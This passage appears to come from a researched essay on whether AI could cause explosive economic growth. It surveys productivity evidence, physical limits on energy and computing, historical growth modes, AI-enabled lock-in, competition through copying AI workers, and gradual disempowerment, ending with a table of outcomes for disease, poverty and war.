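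GATE's forecast will fail partly because nobody invests the way the model assumes. In the model, a planner spends whatever is best for everyone in the long run. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that such a planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. The model is more useful for exploring what investment on that scale might achieve than for predicting what investors will do.

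GATE also makes one assumption that raises its growth estimates and another that lowers them. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* concedes that AI without a body can replace every worker in the model, when in reality it would often need a robot. But the model omits a large source of growth, because its AI doesn't improve any technology outside AI. Epoch AI warns against adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable, since a modeller could get almost any answer that way, though the same is true of leaving bottlenecks out.

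*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models technologies that improve one another and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes singular within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's Φ also depends on how fast machines take over tasks, so the two papers disagree more about how quickly automation will spread than about how an economy works.

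At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, his estimate would add at most about 1 per cent to productivity, and theirs about 7 per cent. Both estimates concern the kinds of AI that businesses could expect to adopt within a decade, so we can infer little from them about superintelligence.

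The Oxford economist Ian Goldin calculates in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking and changed nothing elsewhere, total American or British output would rise by only 20 per cent. Those sectors make up about 20 per cent of the two economies.

A 20 per cent gain spread over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year and nearly double American growth, but over thirty years it would add only 0.6. Goldin's estimate is generous in one respect, since demand for legal documents won't double just because lawyers can write twice as many. If the elasticity of substitution between these industries and the rest were one half, the gain would be about 13 per cent. But he also assumes that AI will do little for construction or care, and the gain would be larger if robots became good enough at that work.

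Goldin thinks AI might even worsen one bottleneck, the need for care workers. It may soon help people with diabetes and other chronic diseases live longer, while progress against dementia lags behind. More people would then need years of care, and a growing share of the workforce would have to provide it.

### What had changed by late 2026

More companies are using AI, but few report large effects. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

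Surveys of managers and workers have also found little economic effect from AI so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 80 per cent said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but the records ruled out average effects of more than 1 per cent on pay or hours. That study covers 2023 and 2024, when AI was much weaker than it is now.

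Software is the clearest example of a large gain in one task producing a smaller gain in output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If each release takes coding and other work in fixed proportions, these figures imply that coding is about 36 per cent of the job. Unlimited free code would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, and the extra programs would still need users.

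American productivity statistics show no explosive growth. Output per hour grew by about 2 per cent a year between late 2019 and 2025, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 and a long-run average of 2.1 per cent. Quarterly figures are too erratic to reveal much. In 2025 output per hour fell in the first quarter, then rose at an annual rate of about 5 per cent in the third.

GDP can also leave out some of the most important benefits of faster research. If AI made a treatment for Alzheimer's disease almost free, families would spend far less on care, and GDP might hardly rise even though millions of people were much better off. Slow growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI was failing to solve medical problems.

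### Delay or bottleneck

One explanation for the small effects is that businesses need time to reorganise. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories didn't make large gains from electricity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Companies that use AI to write the same reports for the same meetings may be making a similar mistake.

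Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then rose sharply from the mid-1990s but slowed again about ten years later, so if a boom does come after a delay, it may not last.

Alternatively, weak links may already be holding AI back. Programmers may write code much faster, but someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it. Those customers have no more time to use software than before. Waiting longer would not help much unless AI also took over these other tasks.

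Both explanations fit the evidence so far, because activity rises before output in both. They differ in what should happen to the companies that adopted AI first. If reorganisation is the problem, companies that rebuilt their work around AI in 2025 should do much better in 2028 than in 2026, and software releases and downloads should start to catch up with coding. If bottlenecks are the problem, these companies' gains should level off soon after adoption.

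Spending patterns would also help show whether weak links are limiting growth. If they are, the tasks that AI does well get cheaper and take a shrinking share of spending, while care, construction and other human work take a growing share, and overall growth stays near 2 per cent. If machines start doing that human work too, its price should stop rising faster than other prices.

The most useful figure would be x, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, because both sides agree that it matters. If x were 4 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent, even Jones and Tonetti's model would predict explosive growth, unless machines remained unable to do some essential tasks. Statistical offices don't measure x, but they could ask a sample of employers each year which tasks still need a person. Growth in the number of robots would be a rough proxy for x in physical work.

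GDP is a poorer test over a year or two. Goldin reports that Elon Musk expects American growth of more than 4 per cent in 2027. Even if Musk is right, we would need to know how much of that growth came from building data centres, which counts towards GDP whether or not anyone makes good use of them.

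## What could follow rapid growth: a plateau, steady growth or a lasting order

However fast AI makes an economy grow, the growth rate cannot keep rising forever. People who ask whether the world would then reach a stable state may mean any of three things:

- a plateau, where technology or output stops rising;
- steady growth, where output keeps rising but its percentage growth rate no longer does;
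- a lasting order, where the same rulers, laws or values persist.

A plateau, steady growth and a lasting order have each occurred without the others. Between about 1000 and 1700, income per person in China did not rise, yet the country had four dynasties. German income per person has grown by an average of a little under 2 per cent a year since 1870, under an empire, a republic, a dictatorship, two rival states and another republic. Britain's Parliament has governed without a break since 1689, while growth rose from almost nothing to about 2 per cent a year.

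The three also might not occur together after an intelligence explosion. Technology might stop improving while rival groups fought over it, or one government might rule for a million years while the economy kept growing.

### A ceiling can be very high

In the previous section, an economy whose machines could replace workers grew at a constant rate because doubling the machines doubled output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that growth stays steady only if this proportion is exact. If a 1 per cent rise in capital raises output by even slightly less than 1 per cent, the economy eventually levels off, and if it raises output by more than 1 per cent, output goes to infinity.

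But an economy with α just below 1 can level off so high that the difference hardly matters. If starting capital counts as 1, and i, A and d again stand for investment, productivity and wear, capital stops growing at

(i × A / d)^(1 / (1 − α))

Suppose people invest half of output, A is 0.8 and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. With α at one third, roughly its value today, capital levels off at about 23 times its starting amount. With α at 0.8 it levels off at about 33,000 times, and with α at 0.95 at about a billion billion times, though energy or materials would run out long before capital reached that level.

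### How far energy use could grow

Energy is the easiest physical limit to calculate, because everything an economy does requires some. Sunlight brings the Earth roughly 9,000 times as much power as people use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give figures that make the ratio about 8,600, while the physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, uses a lower estimate of human consumption that makes it about 9,600. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it becomes N times as large after

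log N / log(1 + g) years

A 9,000-fold increase is only about thirteen doublings, so it takes 308 years at 3 per cent annual growth and 35 years at 30 per cent.

Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could bring such limits within decades, because its electricity use has recently grown by about 15 per cent a year. If all energy use grew at that rate, it would match the sunlight reaching Earth in 65 years. But AI accounts for only 1.5 per cent of electricity use, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of all energy use. Growing at the same rate from that smaller base, AI's energy use alone would take about 108 years to reach that level.

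Heat would cause trouble sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero, so extra heat warms the planet until it radiates as much energy as it gains. The first two rows of the table use Murphy's equation for this balance. They leave out effects such as melting ice, which would increase the warming.

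| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | At 3% growth a year | At 30% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by about 1°C | 100 | 156 years | 18 years |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by about 10°C | 1,000 | 234 years | 26 years |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,000 | 308 years | 35 years |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,034 years | 117 years |

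In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, the economist asks whether technology could beam waste heat away. The physicist replies that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is what remains after people use that energy, and only a little of it can do useful work again.

Solar power on Earth adds much less heat than nuclear fusion or power beamed from space, because most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) overlooks this difference when it calls carbon-free energy only a temporary remedy for heating.

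Some materials could run short earlier still. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* describes solar panels designed to be copied quickly, so that capacity might double within weeks. Building them would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine once they supplied about five times the world's present energy use. But manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater, and other panel designs might avoid caesium, so a good enough inventor could probably get past this limit.

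### Limits on computing and expansion

Computing has a minimum energy cost too. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 240 million times as much energy for one basic calculation. The true room for improvement is smaller, because each calculation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. However, computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less than Landauer's minimum.

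*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that physics would allow 10⁴⁰ calculations a year on Earth. That could run 10¹⁷ AI workers, each with the computing power of a human brain, or about 12 million for every person alive. Even with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, running them would require chips more than a thousand times as efficient as the H100. The paper concludes that physical limits are too far away to block explosive growth this century. The limits probably could not prevent such growth from starting, but an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would reach some of them within a human lifetime.

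Expansion into space would raise the ceiling, but the growth rate would fall over time. Nobody can travel faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of t, so its growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. In the growth equation from the start of the report, this corresponds to p = ⅔, so growth continues forever but each doubling takes longer than the last. Our galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so once the sphere became wider than the disc's thickness, the number of stars within reach would grow only with the square of t.

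Nachtrieb and Smith's formula implies that a civilisation growing by 30 per cent a year would have to expand at the speed of light once it occupied a region about 10 light years in radius, which contains about a dozen stars.

We can't tell from these limits when anyone could build the necessary machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies are, such as the Dyson sphere, a huge set of collectors around the Sun. The essay proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, specify the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and then estimate how long the project would take.

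This kind of work has precedents. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could propel a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a probe design from the 1980s to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle every galaxy within reach. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and nobody has tested Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

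### Can value grow without energy?

Murphy thinks a limit on energy would also stop economic growth. In a reply, Noahpinion agrees that energy use cannot grow exponentially forever. They disagree about whether people could keep producing more value from the same energy, for example through better software, medicine or music.

Murphy supposes that physical goods make up half of an economy when their supply stops growing. If the whole economy still grows tenfold each century, physical goods make up 5 per cent of it after a hundred years and 0.5 per cent after two hundred. The world's food and fuel would then be so cheap relative to incomes that one rich person could buy it all and raise the price. Murphy concludes that essentials would eventually stop shrinking as a share of the economy, and that growth would then stop too. He doesn't expect efficiency gains to help for long either, because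 electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit.

The American economy grew by about 65 per cent between 2000 and 2024 while its energy use stayed roughly flat. But Murphy cites a study which found that much of Switzerland's apparent energy saving came from moving industry abroad. Worldwide, energy use per dollar of output falls by about 1 per cent a year, too slowly to stop total energy use from rising.

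Farmland is a better test of Murphy's claim about essentials, because people cannot do without it and cannot make much more of it. According to the economist Thomas Piketty, British farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700 and is now worth less than a tenth of one year's. Despite this fall, nobody bought up all the land and used it to extort everyone else. Murphy could reply that tractors and fertiliser let fossil fuel replace land, but that nothing will replace energy in the same way.

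In the formula for weak links, they disagree about the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else. If it is one half, unlimited growth in everything else can at most double the economy that Murphy describes, whereas if it is 2, there is no limit. Few people would give up heating for any amount of music, so the elasticity is probably low for essentials, but people who already have enough food and warmth may spend further income on things that need little energy.

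Whichever of them is right about GDP, fixed energy use would still allow much progress on disease. A dose of vaccine, for example, takes very little energy to make.

### What past accelerations suggest

Economic history is the main evidence that growth could settle at a much faster rate. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of world output into three periods of steady growth. In this model, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and now doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period. If growth sped up again by as much as it did in the earlier transitions, output would double every nine to sixteen days.

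Hanson says the data "weakly suggests" such a change within a century. The data can support little more than that, because they include only two earlier changes, with ratios of 246 and 144. If those ratios are typical, a standard calculation gives the next ratio a 95 per cent range from about 0.5, which would be a slowdown, to nearly 70,000.

The figure for industry, a doubling every 6.3 years, is also doubtful. It means growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. Hanson's model treats the present economy as a mixture of farming and industry that is still moving towards that pace, but world growth has stayed near 3 per cent since he wrote.

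Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* mentions the alternative that growth accelerated continuously rather than in separate periods. A forecast based on that idea has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and on that date about 8.3 billion people were alive.

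Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that for most of history population grew faster when there were more people. More people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. This feedback broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more AI workers. Growth could then speed up again, but the new feedback could also stop suddenly, as the earlier one did.

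### Bostrom's four patterns

Economic models usually leave out the possibility that civilisation falls apart. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts the long-run possibilities into four patterns:

- Extinction: people die out and leave no successor. About 99.9 per cent of all the species that ever lived on Earth are already extinct.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls, recovers and falls again.
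- Plateau: technology levels off before it changes the basic conditions of human life.
- Posthumanity: those conditions change greatly. For example, people live for more than 500 years on average, or the population exceeds a trillion.

A civilisation that reached technological maturity and stopped there would belong under posthumanity, since its technology would have changed human life so much.

Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse would be hard to sustain, because it needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. A plateau needs something that stops progress permanently, and he finds no physical law that would do so below the posthuman level. If the remaining technology is merely difficult, people can eventually develop it, provided they can do so in manageable steps.

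Both patterns also become less likely to last as time passes. If a civilisation on a plateau has a 5 per cent chance of leaving it each century, whether through progress or disaster, the chance that it is still there is 36 per cent after 2,000 years and less than 1 per cent after 10,000 years. A small yearly risk of extinction adds up in the same way, even after a civilisation has cured its diseases. These calculations assume a constant chance of change, but a government with superintelligent AI might be able to reduce that chance to almost nothing.

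### How AI could make an order last

Human institutions rarely last long. Zachary Elkins and colleagues estimated that half of national constitutions since 1789 lasted 19 years or less. Rulers die, their successors want different things, soldiers refuse orders, and rivals invade.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could remove most of these causes of change. Founders could record their values in great detail and leave copies of an AI that understood them, which later AIs could consult about what the founders would have wanted. Software does not age, and if one system started to drift, others could compare it with the original and restore it. AI could also do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so a government would no longer depend on people who might turn against it.

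Making copies is an effective way to preserve information. Suppose each copy of a set of values has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and any copy that differs from the majority is repaired each year. The values are lost only if most of the copies become corrupted in the same year. On average, a single copy lasts 100 years, three copies last about 3,400 years, and nine last about 80 million years.

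That calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. If all nine had the same flaw, they would all make the same mistake. Even perfect copying wouldn't settle how to apply an old rule to a situation its writers never imagined, though the preserved AI might give an answer.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution is possible, but not that anyone will build it. Someone would first have to learn how to make AI reliably pursue a chosen set of values, which nobody can do yet. The institution would also need either enough economic and military power to defeat every opponent or an agreement among most of the world's major powers to protect it.

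*What is lock-in* quotes a definition from Riedel that requires a single highest authority with stable values. Such an authority need not be a dictator, since it might guarantee free elections and a ban on biological weapons and otherwise leave people alone.

### Competition and copying

If no single authority exists, competition could undo almost any arrangement. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests nearly everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little more on its people's comfort and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years the second group owns only about 1 per cent of the total, so hardly anyone lives as it does, even if its way of life is better.

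Competition could also push incomes down to the minimum needed to survive. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until most people live at subsistence. Modern birth rates have so far proved him wrong, but Bostrom (2009) thinks he would eventually be right if the conditions of human life stopped changing. Groups that had more children would gradually make up most of the population, and Earth's resources are limited. This would take many generations with people, but it could happen much faster with AIs because a company can copy one in minutes.

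Suppose an AI worker costs £1 an hour to run and earns £20. Its owner gains £19 an hour from each extra copy, so owners keep making copies until competition brings the pay down to about £1. A person doing the same job then also earns about £1 an hour, too little for food and rent. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described such a world, where most workers are software copies of human brains and earn barely enough to keep running.

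New resources would not solve this problem for long. After an expanding civilisation's first century in space, its resources grow by at most 3 per cent a year, and more slowly each year after that. If its population grows faster than its resources, each member's share keeps shrinking.

Subsistence pay for AI would not necessarily be a disaster. If AI systems feel nothing, low pay would not harm them. People who own the systems, or the energy they run on, would be rich.

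Governments could limit the copying of AI systems, but the limit would work only if nearly everyone obeyed it. Suppose a group that runs only 0.1 per cent of all AI systems ignores the limit and doubles its number each year, while everyone else's stays the same. After ten years, the group would run about half of the world's AI systems. To prevent this, governments would have to carry out worldwide inspections and punish cheats for as long as copying remained possible. A world order strong enough to prevent subsistence might also be strong enough to lock in the wishes of whoever controlled it.

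Competition does not always destroy an order, however. If several powers had divided up all the available resources and each could defend its share, a faster-growing power could not easily expand at the others' expense, and each could keep its own way of life. This depends on whether advanced weapons favour the attacker or the defender, which nobody can predict.

### Contributors, owners or bystanders

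People's position after rapid growth would depend on whether they still did essential work, owned the machines that did it, or did neither.

As long as some essential tasks, such as nursing in a care home, need people, those who do them could earn a great deal, because these tasks would take a growing share of spending. But once a machine could do a task as well as a person, the price of running the machine would limit what anyone could earn from that task.

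After that, people could still live on what they owned, a possibility Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine in their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Until now, accumulating machines has also helped workers, because each worker is more valuable when there are more machines per worker. If machines replace workers completely, this stops and nearly all income goes to owners. Those who save most and earn the highest returns then own an ever larger share of the wealth. Trammell and Patel think only a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, could prevent extreme inequality.

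Unequal growth can still make almost everyone rich in absolute terms. At a return of 30 per cent a year, savings of £1,000 grow to about £190,000 in twenty years. But the poorest half of humanity owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth, and many people own nothing that would grow.

Transfers could help them at little cost to the owners. If world output were 100 times its present level, a 1 per cent tax shared equally would give every person about $14,000 a year, today's average world income. Ending poverty would then be technically easy, but it would be hard to make sure that whoever controlled the economy kept paying the tax.

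*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why governments and companies might stop treating people well. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need workers and customers. If AI can fill all these roles, elections and laws may remain, but the people in charge lose much of their reason to respect them. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because each government or company that replaces people gains an advantage over those that do not. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to defend themselves in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.

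Oil provides a partial test. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and many oil-rich countries are dictatorships, though political scientists disagree about how much oil explains this. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that a country's institutions at the time of a windfall can matter more than the windfall.

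Norway's politicians still needed Norwegian workers and voters, so an economy run entirely by AI would be a harder case. But Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate what people could do with AI's help. Citizens with superintelligent advisers might notice that they were losing influence and organise to stop it while they still had enough power to succeed.

Space could make early decisions especially hard to reverse. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so the first group to collect even a tiny fraction of it could become far richer than everyone else combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that governments should start work on property claims in space before an intelligence explosion begins.

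### Which outcomes would solve people's problems

The table assumes that AI has made all the necessary discoveries, and gives the likely result for people under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Disease | Poverty | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting agreement among several powers, with income from AI widely shared | Mostly solved | Solved | Unlikely while the agreement holds |
| One permanent ruler | Solved for those the ruler favours | Up to the ruler | Ended, by force if necessary |
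| Open competition, with most people owning some capital | Solved for owners | Solved while property rights last | Still possible |
| Open competition, with most people owning nothing | Cures exist, but few can pay | Worse than now | Still possible |
| Recurrent collapse | Solved, then lost again | Returns | A likely cause of collapse |

Either a high plateau or steady growth could occur in any of the first four rows. A cure for cancer would still work if the economy stopped growing, but a patient without income or rights might not receive it. Who controls the economy would therefore matter more to most people than how long growth continued.

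Even the arrangement in the first row could preserve serious wrongs if nobody could change it. In 1800 doctors had a vaccine against smallpox, and slavery was legal in most of the world's empires. An unchangeable order founded that year might have eradicated smallpox but kept slavery legal. Its founders could have avoided this by making only a few rules permanent, including one that let later generations amend the rest. They would then have had to accept that their descendants might reject some of their values.
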